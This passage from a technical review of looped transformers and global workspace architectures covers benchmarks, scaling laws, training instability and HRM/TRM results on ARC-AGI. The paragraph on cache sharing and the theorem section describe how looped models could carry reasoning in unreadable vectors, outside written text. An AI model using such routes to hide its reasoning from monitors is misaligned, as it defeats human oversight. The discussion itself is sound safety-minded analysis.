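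On MMLU, the trained gate reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.35% with all four loops. A much simpler rule, which stops when the state has almost stopped changing, came within one or two points of the gate at moderate depths. Huginn can use a similar rule without a gate, stopping when two successive loops give nearly the same predictions. On a conversation benchmark, this lowered its score only from 5.63 to 5.56. These results make a trained gate hard to justify unless small differences in accuracy matter.

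Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a small router to set how many times each token goes through the loop. In one version, the router selects which tokens will continue at each loop. In the other, it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. The number of passes depends on context, so the same word can receive different amounts of computation in different sentences.

Exiting early may not save computation in practice. Raschka points out that Ouro's released code runs all four passes before it selects an output. Variable depth also caused problems when Zhu and colleagues tried to train the model further with reinforcement learning, because the fast software for generating practice answers is designed for every token to take the same path.

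### Sharing the cache

The cache would shrink to its ordinary size if all loops could share one set of entries. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Ouro 1.4B, using GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH500:

| Entries kept while writing the answer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92 | 82.40 |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 |
| Average of the four | 78.73 | 78.52 |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 |

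Keeping only the last loop's entries cuts this part of the cache to a quarter and reduces accuracy only slightly on these two tests. The method works only while the model writes its answer. Sharing entries while the model read the prompt lowered its GSM8K score by more than ten points. The Nanbeige lab tested a version that shared its cache between passes. This halved the cache, but the version consistently performed worse, so the released model keeps separate entries. Huginn's score on the conversation benchmark didn't drop when Geiping and colleagues limited it to four sets of entries and let later loops overwrite earlier ones.

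Sharing also matters for oversight because it could let a chain of dependent steps continue from token to token without passing through the text. With separate caches, the first loop on a new token can read only what first loops computed for earlier tokens. If it reads entries from the last loop instead, it starts with the results of deep computation on earlier tokens. Huginn has an optional setting with the same effect, which starts each token from the previous token's final state and saves one or two loops. There is no sign that either model uses this route for hidden reasoning, since neither had it in training. But anyone reviewing a looped model should treat its cache settings as part of the architecture rather than as a deployment detail.

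### Converting an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive, so an organisation that already has a good transformer may prefer to add loops to it. The Nanbeige lab compared the two approaches and found that training from scratch worked significantly better, presumably because the layers had all of training to adapt to repeated use.

Repeating some layers of a finished model without retraining takes less compute. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) does this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. After the last loop, the model makes one more pass through the repeated layers to write a cache of normal size. Scores on the main tests rose whether that pass started from the state before the loops or the state after them. Starting from the state before the loops worked better for long prompts with step-by-step reasoning, while starting from the state after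 them worked better for short structured answers. Omitting the cache entries ruined the model's performance. This conversion is a low-compute first experiment, but it does not show what a model trained to loop could do.

### How training fails

A loop magnifies small errors. If each pass makes the state 10% larger, 32 passes make it 21 times larger. Geiping and colleagues' first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, each loop mixed the tokens' states a little more until they were all the same, and training stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were as good after one loop as after 32. The team succeeded after adding normalisation before and after each part of a layer and cutting the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to a tenth of its original value.

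The second failure is easy to miss because the training loss can look normal. A state that stops changing may mean that the model has finished its computation or that it never used the loop. Testing the model at several loop counts can distinguish these cases. If the model does as well with one loop as with all of them, the recurrent component adds computation without improving performance.

Several groups worked on stability in 2026. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, simplify the update by leaving out the transformer layers and keeping only the step that mixes the old state with the input:

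s(r+1) = A s(r) + B e

If A were a single number, the state would settle at 10 × B e for A = 0.9 and grow without limit for A above 1. In a real model A is a matrix, and for the state to settle, its spectral radius, which determines whether repeated multiplication makes vectors grow or shrink, must be below 1. Huginn's method of combining state and input does not enforce this. In the runs that failed, the spectral radius had risen to 1 or more.

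Parcae makes A a diagonal matrix whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. Prairie and colleagues compared it with two Huginn-style models at five learning rates. The model without Huginn's extra normalisation trained successfully only at the lowest rate, and the one with it only at the lowest two. Parcae trained successfully at all five. Larger runs still had jumps in the loss late in training, which the simplified equation does not account for. The team fixed these by also normalising e.

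Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, identify a separate problem that comes from sharing weights. In a model with four loops, each weight receives four corrections for every training example. If these point the same way, the weight changes four times as much, and the change affects all four loops. The total effect can be sixteen times that of one correction in one layer, compared with four times for four separate layers. *DeepLoop* compensates by making each layer's output smaller relative to the state it modifies. This made almost no difference with one loop but lowered the prediction error at every higher loop count tested, as expected from this explanation.

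Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, change the path the state takes. When they looped a six-layer stack 12 times, training collapsed within the first 2,000 steps. Their redesign passes each loop's result to every layer of the next loop through attention, rather than only to the first layer. The new model trained stably with 12 loops and no extra parameters. *LT2* found that the type of attention also affects stability. One type that carries a state over time caused training to diverge in a looped model, while some mixtures of attention types trained more smoothly than standard attention.

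Researchers developed all these fixes on small models. The largest model Prairie and colleagues trained has 1.3 billion parameters, and the other two groups used models roughly the size of the smaller GPT-2 models from 2019. A developer planning a much larger looped model should budget for failed runs.

### Running more loops than in training

Adding loops after training can make a looped model's answers worse, although the chance that it might improve them is one attraction of looping. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B scored 76.4% with the four loops it had in training, 71.9% with five and 39.3% with eight. The base version lost only about two points on MMLU over the same range. Long worked answers may suffer more because each token depends on the ones before it, so errors can build up.

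*Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that a growing state does not explain. Ouro normalises its state between loops. On a true-or-false logic task, where guessing gives 50%, Ouro 2.6B scored 64.2% with four loops and still 58.3% with 32. When the researchers removed the normalisation between loops, the score was zero from the fourth loop onward, because the model no longer gave either of the permitted answers. Yet the size of the state never changed by more than a factor of about two.

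They then trained small models from scratch, with 16 random seeds for each design. Models trained without normalisation between loops did at least as well as those trained with it, and did better at loop counts other than the one used in training, so the normalisation is not essential in itself. Ouro failed because its later layers had been trained on states from one kind of loop and then received states from another. The small models have only 19 million parameters and solve artificial tasks, so the result may not fully apply to larger ones. It is still a good reason to repeat both performance and safety tests after any change to the loop, including a change in the number of passes.

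## Measuring what recurrence buys

The measured benefit of looping depends on which ordinary model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a model stores 12 layers and applies them twice. An ordinary 12-layer model has the same number of parameters but does half as much computation. An ordinary 24-layer model does the same amount of computation, at the same effective depth, but has twice as many parameters. A looped model usually beats an unlooped one with the same number of parameters, which matters when storage is limited. But looping also multiplies the computation needed for training, so a laboratory with a fixed training budget needs to know whether the looped model also beats the 24-layer model, which is much harder to do.

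The compute and memory needed to run a looped model depend on the same choice. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, calculated both for an 80-gigabyte chip, starting from an ordinary 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. If the number of parameters stays the same and the middle layers run eight times, the model does 6.4 times as much arithmetic per token, and the chip can handle 16 conversations of about 4,000 tokens at once, down from 105. If the looped block shrinks so that the effective depth stays at 20, the weights fall from 2.55 to 0.98 gigabytes and the arithmetic hardly changes. But the chip can still handle only 108 conversations, because the attention cache takes up most of the memory.

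### Reasoning gains more than memory

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with both kinds of baseline, starting with artificial tasks. An ordinary 12-layer model learned to add 32 three-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, while a one-layer model got none right. Looping that single layer 12 times raised its accuracy to 99.6%. Addition takes many steps but little stored knowledge, so one layer's parameters were enough.

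They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The main baseline had 24 layers and a billion parameters. Each looped model stored fewer layers but reused them, so it also applied 24 layers in total. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent. Closed-book questions test facts the model has memorised, open-book questions come with the relevant text, and reasoning primitives are short synthetic puzzles that need no stored facts.

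| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping four layers six times closed about half the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models on closed-book questions, and it beat the 24-layer model on the reasoning primitives. The maths results are less clear. Twelve layers run twice beat the baseline by five points, but looped models with eight, six and four layers scored 28.4, 29.8 and 24.8, about the same as the baseline or worse. The safer conclusion is that looping preserves most of a model's maths ability as its parameters shrink, rather than that it improves that ability.

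The split also depends on which layers repeat. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle of a 12-layer model, its closed-book score rose to 11.0, almost level with the baseline, and its maths score fell to 28.3. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with middle-layer looping helping with maths but not consistently with stored knowledge. A designer should therefore test where to place the loop on the tasks that matter instead of relying on either study.

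Extra loops bring diminishing returns. In these experiments, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from 4 to 8 layer applications helped about as much as going from 24 to 48. Returns from adding new layers diminished in the same way.

Another experiment suggests that a model can get much of the benefit of a loop without having one. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. All 24 layers kept their own weights, so the model could hold as much information as before but needed just as much storage. Its prediction error hardly changed, but its maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and its score on reasoning primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. An organisation that wants better reasoning at a given cost, and has room for the weights, could try this method before changing the architecture.

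### Loops in place of written steps

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that loops can do work that an ordinary transformer of fixed depth has to do by writing out intermediate steps. In the card-shuffling problem, a single layer can combine n shuffles if it runs log₂ n times, rounded up, so a thousand shuffles need ten loops. The layer must be wide, though. Five cards have 120 possible orders, and the construction uses a hidden unit for each of the 14,400 pairs of orders.

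A more general theorem covers any chain of thought. If an ordinary transformer with L layers writes m tokens of reasoning, some looped model with only a few more layers and slightly larger vectors can reach the same output after m loops. The looped model receives the input followed by m blank tokens, and each loop fills in one blank and leaves the other positions unchanged. A counter tracks which position comes next. Attention fetches the result from the position before it, and the feed-forward part converts that result into the vector of the token that the ordinary model would have written. The looped model therefore goes through the same chain of thought in vectors that nobody can read.

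The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also requires one loop per token of reasoning, so replacing a 1,000-token chain would take 1,000 loops, whereas Ouro uses four. But the card example shows that one loop can sometimes replace many written steps, so the number of loops doesn't firmly limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out.

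### What a loop is worth in parameters

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a repeated layer contributes compared with a new one. They trained 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model made 20 layer applications: two entry layers, two exit layers, and 16 in the middle that came from a smaller and smaller block as the number of loops rose. Models of the same width therefore needed about the same computation per token. The results fit this formula:

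L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_loop)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the prediction error on new text, and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes. N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_loop is the number in the looped block, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repetition helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would achieve nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

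The table applies this to an ordinary 20-layer, billion-parameter model and to looped models of the same width. It leaves out the small layer that feeds the input into each loop, so the four-loop model has 400 million parameters here and 410 million in the study.

| Loops | Layers stored | Parameters stored | Looped block counts as | Performs like an unlooped model with | Costs as much to train as one with |
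|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 million | 1 block | 1,000 million | 1,000 million |
| 2 | 12 | 600 million | 1.38 blocks | 750 million | 1,000 million |
| 4 | 8 | 400 million | 1.89 blocks | 580 million | 1,000 million |
| 8 | 6 | 300 million | 2.60 blocks | 460 million | 1,000 million |

With two loops, the model gains the equivalent of 150 million parameters but uses as much extra computation as adding 400 million real ones. Four loops gain the equivalent of 180 million for the computation of 600 million, and eight gain 160 million for the computation of 700 million. Looping is therefore an inefficient use of training computation on this measure, though a reasonable way to get more from limited storage. The figure of 1.38 for two loops applies only to the repeated block, and the whole two-loop model counts as 1.25 times its stored size.

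Schwethelm and colleagues trained another pair of models with about 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, and the four-loop model's penalty was similar. The penalty varied by task. The exponent was 0.58 when fitted to factual questions alone and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so a loop helps more when the answer is in the prompt. On maths problems and reasoning primitives, the differences between models were no larger than those between repeated runs.

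That last result does not confirm the advantage on reasoning primitives that Saunshi and colleagues found. Scale may explain the disagreement, since small models may be too weak at reasoning for a difference to appear. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Saunshi and colleagues' billion-parameter baseline used about 70 times as much compute as the largest budget in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment. Neither study settles whether looping improves reasoning at equal compute.

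The exponent also depends on how designers build and train the loop. Schwethelm and colleagues tried sending the error signal back through only the later loops, as Huginn's developers did. This saved computation, which allowed training on more text and so lowered the prediction error. But φ dropped to 0.38, so each loop was less useful. Adding a second parallel path for information between loops, a technique called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65. The four-loop model in the table would then perform like one with 690 million parameters instead of 580 million. The ordinary baseline did not get hyperconnections, which might have improved it too.

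### Ouro and Loopie

Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size. They compared it with finished models from other companies. The table compares Ouro with two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and its last two rows are for versions with further training in written reasoning.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
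| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.35 | 73.19 | 74.60 | 76.63 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.02 | 70.95 | 80.46 | 77.65 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.92 | 72.86 | 81.58 | 83.09 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.40 | 59.60 | 90.85 | 62.30 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 59.1 |

These scores are good for the storage Ouro needs but, like Astra's, they can't show how much looping contributed. Ouro and Qwen3 learned from different data, and the last stage of Ouro's basic training included many worked answers to questions. With its four loops, Ouro 2.6B does more arithmetic per token than Qwen3-8B, but it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so its total training computation was about 30% of Qwen3-8B's.

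Some of the baseline scores also look unreliable. Google's Gemma 3 1B gets 41% on MATH500 but only 2% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests that answer formatting affected the scores. Ouro's large lead on MATH500 shrinks or reverses when the reasoning versions are compared on harder tests. On AIME 2025, Ouro 2.6B trails Qwen3-8B by 16 points.

A separate controlled experiment by Zhu and colleagues is more informative about the cause. Looped and unlooped models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped ones were better at tasks that required combining facts. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar split between memory and reasoning. Looping is therefore unlikely to help a system whose main job is to recall facts.

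*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Ouro 2.6B should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, because four loops multiply training compute by four. By the same reasoning, it compares Huginn with a model of 112 billion parameters. That figure is too high, because Huginn repeats only four of its eight layers. Huginn performs 132 layer applications, 16.5 times the number of layers it stores, so a fair comparison would be with a model of no more than about 58 billion parameters.

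They tried to meet this standard with Loopie, a looped mixture-of-experts model released in July 2026. Each of its layers contains many alternative sub-networks, and each token uses only a few. Loopie stores 20 billion parameters and uses two billion for any one token. Unlike Ouro, it runs each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next. In a smaller version of Loopie, repeating each layer in place did worse at first than repeating the whole stack, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

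Gao and colleagues compared Loopie, a looped model, with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that they trained themselves on 800 billion tokens. This baseline had 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active. They matched the two models by measured training time on the same hardware. Loopie stores 27 layers and the baseline stores 48, which freed enough memory for each chip to process twice as much text at a time. This made the chips more efficient, and the designers used the time saved to make Loopie wider. Loopie was behind early in training, passed the baseline after roughly 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. Looped models also beat their baselines at four smaller sizes.

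Loopie is the best evidence that looping can be worthwhile under a training budget, but that budget is measured in time. Its layers do about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token as the baseline's, and matching the baseline's training time depends on a memory saving that another laboratory's hardware might not reproduce. An organisation that runs the model for millions of users would pay for the extra arithmetic but might not get the saving, which arises during training. The eight benchmarks, which include MMLU, mostly test knowledge, reading and common sense, so the comparison is weak evidence about hard reasoning.

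Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of adding more fell quickly. When they compared models with several loops to models with the same multiple of stored layers, the second loop brought the largest marginal benefit. The iso-depth law is consistent with this, since going from one loop to two gives the largest gain in effective parameters per unit of extra compute.

### Whether the gain grows with scale

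A small advantage could become important if it grew with the training budget. In September 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested this in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tuned each design separately, trained it at a range of sizes, and calculated how much compute an ordinary transformer would need to reach the same prediction error, as a multiple of the design's own compute. A multiple of 1.25 means the transformer would need 25% more.

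Their designs differ in three ways. Some add a "boundary operator", which combines normalisation and input injection between blocks. An ordinary model can use both without looping. Some run the middle block twice, either with shared weights (a loop) or with separate ones. Some increase the number of passes from two to four during training.

| Design | Advantage at 10¹⁸ operations | Advantage at 10²⁰ operations |
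|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator, no loop | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Two passes growing to four, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Two passes growing to four, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Most of the values for shared weights follow from ratios that Chen and colleagues report between the designs. The advantage of every design in the table grows with scale. But the two-loop model does no better than a model with the boundary operator and no loop, so the operator accounts for nearly all of the two-loop model's advantage. Comparing the looped model only with a plain transformer would have made the loop seem responsible. Increasing the number of loops late in training does help, but growing the model with separate weights helps more. Chen and colleagues recommend separate weights when storage is not a constraint.

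The largest run, a model that grew to 7.4 billion parameters with separate weights, matched an estimated score for GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version with about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that difference comes from six years of other changes in data and training methods. Compared with an ordinary transformer in the same setting, the compute advantage was a factor of 1.8.

Looping did much better when training data were scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, which leads larger models to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. Looping adds depth without adding parameters that could store memorised text. The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest, and looping matched the ordinary design's best loss with 2.2 times less compute. The baseline was strong,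 since it had the boundary operator and the researchers adjusted its protection against memorising at every size. A hospital or company training on a small collection of its own documents therefore has a better reason to try looping than a laboratory with plenty of fresh text.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known recent claim for brain-like recurrence comes from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by the Singapore laboratory Sapient. Its model, HRM, has 27 million parameters, far fewer than any of the networks above. Sapient based it on the brain's hierarchy of timescales, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the computation as a series of high-level cycles, each containing several steps of the fast module.

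Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. These puzzles were hard for large language models at the time, and Sapient said it had trained HRM on only about 1,000 examples.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 32% score was impressive for such a small network, and the drop from 41% on the public puzzles was too small to suggest that HRM had merely fitted them. The team then changed one part of the system at a time to find what produced the performance.

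Around its two modules HRM has an outer loop. After each burst of computation the model produces a draft answer and a score that determines whether to stop or continue. If it continues, the draft goes through another burst. The training set-up also matters. HRM learns from many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or flipped or the colours swapped, and takes a majority vote over its answers to the copies. These were the main findings:

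| Change to the system | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two outer loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight outer loops instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training with up to 16 outer loops but answering with one | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Training only on the puzzles used for the test | 31% instead of 41% |
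| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Even the five-point difference may overstate its contribution, because HRM used more computation than the transformer that replaced it, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. With a single outer loop, the two scored the same. Huang and colleagues' later test of fast and slow states in a looped language model also suggests that such a hierarchy adds little.

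The outer loop is itself a form of recurrence, so the results are evidence for repeated refinement and against the specific mechanism that Sapient took from the brain. ARC Prize compares the outer loop to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Much of the loop's benefit came from using it during training. A model trained with many loops kept most of the benefit when it answered with only one, so it may be possible to train with an outer loop and leave it out of the deployed system.

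HRM's 1,000 training examples included the example pairs from the puzzles that researchers later used to test it. The rules allow this because the model never saw the answers. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a code number and can attempt only puzzles whose numbers appeared in its training data, so a new puzzle requires a new training run. A language model can read the examples in its prompt and answer at once, so comparing the two by parameter count alone leaves out most of their differences.

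### Smaller successors, and the benchmark today

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) dropped the hierarchy. A single network with about seven million parameters repeatedly updates a draft answer and a separate latent state. ARC Prize gave the work first prize for papers in 2025 and lists scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM did slightly better than HRM's original claim with about a quarter of the parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), a later design in the same family, notes analyses that credit HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than to an explicit hierarchy.

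TRM's score also depends on more than recurrence. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025), an independent study of the released model, found that altered copies of the puzzles and majority voting account for much of its performance. An ordinary network can use both techniques, so a fair baseline for TRM should use them too.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 had surpassed these scores by March 2026, reaching 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. It cost $11.40 per puzzle on the first set and $38.90 on the second, compared with about $1.50 for HRM, so the small networks still have a price advantage. The large system also uses a refinement loop, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the central theme of that year's progress, but it refines programs that it writes, runs and ranks. People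 can read these programs to check what rule the system has found. HRM does not produce a readable rule, and ARC Prize suspects that its approach will not generalise for that reason.

In August 2026 the company Pathway published results on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for its model BDH-CQ. Pathway had designed the model's predecessor to imitate how connections between neurons strengthen during learning. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the company's claim that BDH-CQ costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. This claim compares two whole systems, so it can't show whether the resemblance to neurons is responsible for the lower cost. Comparing BDH-CQ with a transformer of the same size and training set-up, as was done for HRM, would be a better test.

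HRM-Text, a successor to HRM that works with language, has a billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train. Chen and colleagues describe it as competitive with open models of two to seven billion parameters on reasoning tests. Its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and responses, while most language models learn first from ordinary text. Chen and colleagues point out that this difference makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from looping.

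## Adding a global workspace

Looping gives a model more steps of computation, while a global workspace changes how the model's parts share information at each step. The parts compete to write to a small store that all of them can read. Ordinary attention has no such store, since any token can take information directly from any earlier one. To show that a workspace helps, designers need to vary its capacity, or block the broadcast of its contents to the other parts, and see whether performance falls. They also need a baseline of equal size, because a workspace adds parameters.

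### Competing for a few slots

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar et al., 2021) replaces the direct connections between a network's modules with a workspace of a few slots, each holding one vector. The modules can be the positions in a transformer's input or, in other architectures, separate small networks.

The modules first write to the slots:

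M ← softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V, where Q = M W_q, K = R W_k and V = R W_v

M holds the contents of the slots, one per row, and R the states of the modules. The W matrices are learned, and d is the length of a key. The model compares a query from each slot with a key from each module, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The slot then takes in the modules' values in those proportions, and a learned gate sets how much of its old content remains. Next, every module reads:

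h_k ← h_k + Σ_j s_kj v_j

Here h_k is the state of module k, v_j is a value computed from slot j, and s_kj is the weight module k gives that slot, again from a softmax over query-key scores.

Suppose a self-driving car has modules for hazards, lane position and the radio, and their scores for a single slot are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If their values are 10, 4 and −2, the slot receives the weighted sum, 7.45. Under a stricter rule that Goyal and colleagues also tested, only the k highest-scoring modules can write. With k = 2, the radio module can't write, the other weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the slot receives 8.39. All three modules then read the slot, so the radio module could turn the volume down in response to a hazard even though it wrote nothing.

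A workspace can also save computation. If an image has 256 patches and every patch attends to every patch, the model makes 65,536 comparisons. If the patches instead exchange information through a workspace with eight slots, the model makes 4,096 comparisons, half to write to the slots and half to read from them.

Goyal and colleagues tested the capacity limit on videos of bouncing balls. They added a workspace to SCOFF, an existing modular network, and varied the number of slots. The separation score measures how well the network keeps the balls apart internally, with 1 being perfect.

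| Slots | Separation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The workspace's capacity clearly mattered. Going from five slots to ten removed nearly all the gain, even though it added few parameters, if any, because all slots use the same learned matrices. Two slots did worse than no workspace, and picking the best of five settings after seeing the scores inflates the result. A designer would probably have to search for the right number of slots on each new task.

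The other gains were smaller or harder to attribute. On CATER, where a model must locate a hidden object at the end of a video, a transformer scored 71.3% with a workspace and 70.8% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. When a modular network moved between Atari games, the workspace raised its median score by 11 to 13%. In generating rows of handwritten digits, with models of 1 to 1.8 million parameters, the workspace cut the error of a modular transformer by 16%. It also improved the same kind of modular transformer on WikiText-103, a language test, but that baseline did poorly and the comparison included no ordinary transformer.

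In some of these tests the workspace was hardly a bottleneck. The CATER model had eight slots for only ten input positions. In the language model, the four modules at each position together held 1,024 numbers and the two slots held 2,048, so any benefit there must have come from something other than limited storage. Limiting the number of writers gave the best language result, but on CATER it scored slightly lower than letting all positions write.

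Further ablations used questions about coloured shapes. Replacing the workspace with two rounds of ordinary attention made the model clearly worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. A model with both a workspace and ordinary attention learned more slowly than one with only the workspace, which suggests that forcing all information through the workspace helps. None of the ablations kept the workspace but stopped some modules from reading it, so they don't show how much the broadcast contributes.

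Any narrow channel might work as well as a workspace. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes a control that could settle this. Its small agent has a workspace with four slots, which the experimenters can reduce to none, and a second component that compresses information about the agent's own state. To check whether the second component did anything special, the experimenters replaced it with ordinary compressors of the same size, including a fixed random one. Replacing the workspace in the same way would show whether it offers more than compression.

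### Linking networks that are already trained

In 2021 Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed using a workspace to connect networks that specialise in different kinds of data, such as images and text. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a version with one vision network and one language network. They froze both networks and trained only small encoders, which map each network's vectors into the workspace, and decoders, which map them back.

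For an image x and its caption y, both already converted to vectors, the training has four goals:

- **Translation:** d_t(e_v(x)) = y. The image, sent through the workspace, should come out as its caption, and the reverse.
- **Contrastive alignment:** e_v(x) should match e_t(y) in the workspace, but not the vector of any other caption.
- **Half cycle:** d_v(e_v(x)) = x. An image that enters the workspace and returns should be unchanged.
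- **Full cycle:** d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = x. An image translated into text and back should also be unchanged.

The model minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all four goals. Only the first two need matched pairs of images and captions, which are expensive to collect. The cycles can use unpaired images and captions, but they can't replace pairs completely. For example, if a model has to match the letters a, b and c to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, all six one-to-one matchings return each letter to itself after a round trip. Specifying that a goes with 1 and c with 3 leaves only one possible matching.

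The main test used 500,000 small synthetic images, each showing one coloured shape. A model trained with the cycles on 5,000 matched pairs translated between images and lists of attributes about as well as a model trained without them on 30,000. Across two synthetic datasets, the cycles reduced the number of matched pairs needed by a factor of four to seven. The project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, gives a factor of five to ten, which is more than the paper supports.

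The workspace isn't responsible for this saving. All the models had the same architecture and differed only in their training goals, so Devillers and colleagues could separate the effect of the cycles from that of the shared space:

| Training goals | Shared workspace | Needs fewer pairs to translate | Aligns images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | No | No |
| Translation and full cycle | No | Yes | No |
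| Translation and contrastive | Yes | No | Yes |
| All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An organisation that only wants to reduce the number of captions it needs could therefore use the cycles without a workspace. But the workspace helps with transfer. Devillers and colleagues trained a classifier to find the odd one out among three images, then gave it text descriptions instead. The classifier still worked well with a workspace, but its accuracy fell considerably without one.

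Another test used real photographs from ImageNet. A simple classifier that took the workspace as input identified them with 55.7% accuracy when training had used all four goals, and 50.3% when it had used only contrastive alignment, which leaves the decoders untrained and so prevents broadcast. The full version added three training goals at once, so the gain could come from either broadcast or the extra training. The frozen vision network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the test mostly measures how much of what the network learned carries over to the workspace.

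These experiments don't test a capacity limit. In the main experiment, the workspace held 12 numbers, as many as each network supplied. The networks also didn't compete for the workspace, because only one of the two used it at a time. Most of the results come from a single training run per setting.

Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) later added the competition in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. They froze a trained workspace and attached a small selector that weighs the inputs when some are noisy or damaged. Because nothing else changed, they could attribute the gain in robustness to the selector. It needed far fewer trainable parameters than attention trained together with the whole system, and it transferred better to new tasks.

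*Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) gave a workspace to agents that learn by trial and error, then removed one of their two kinds of input. Agents with a workspace performed nearly as well as before, while the performance of those without one collapsed. This held whether or not the agent had a world model, so the robustness came from the workspace representation. That representation could be robust because of the training that aligns the inputs, rather than because of limited capacity or competition.

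### Adding a workspace to a finished language model

Both designs so far involve training new connections between modules. *MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) goes further and redesigns the attention layer around a trainable memory of abstract concepts. A company with a good language model would rather keep its existing layers.

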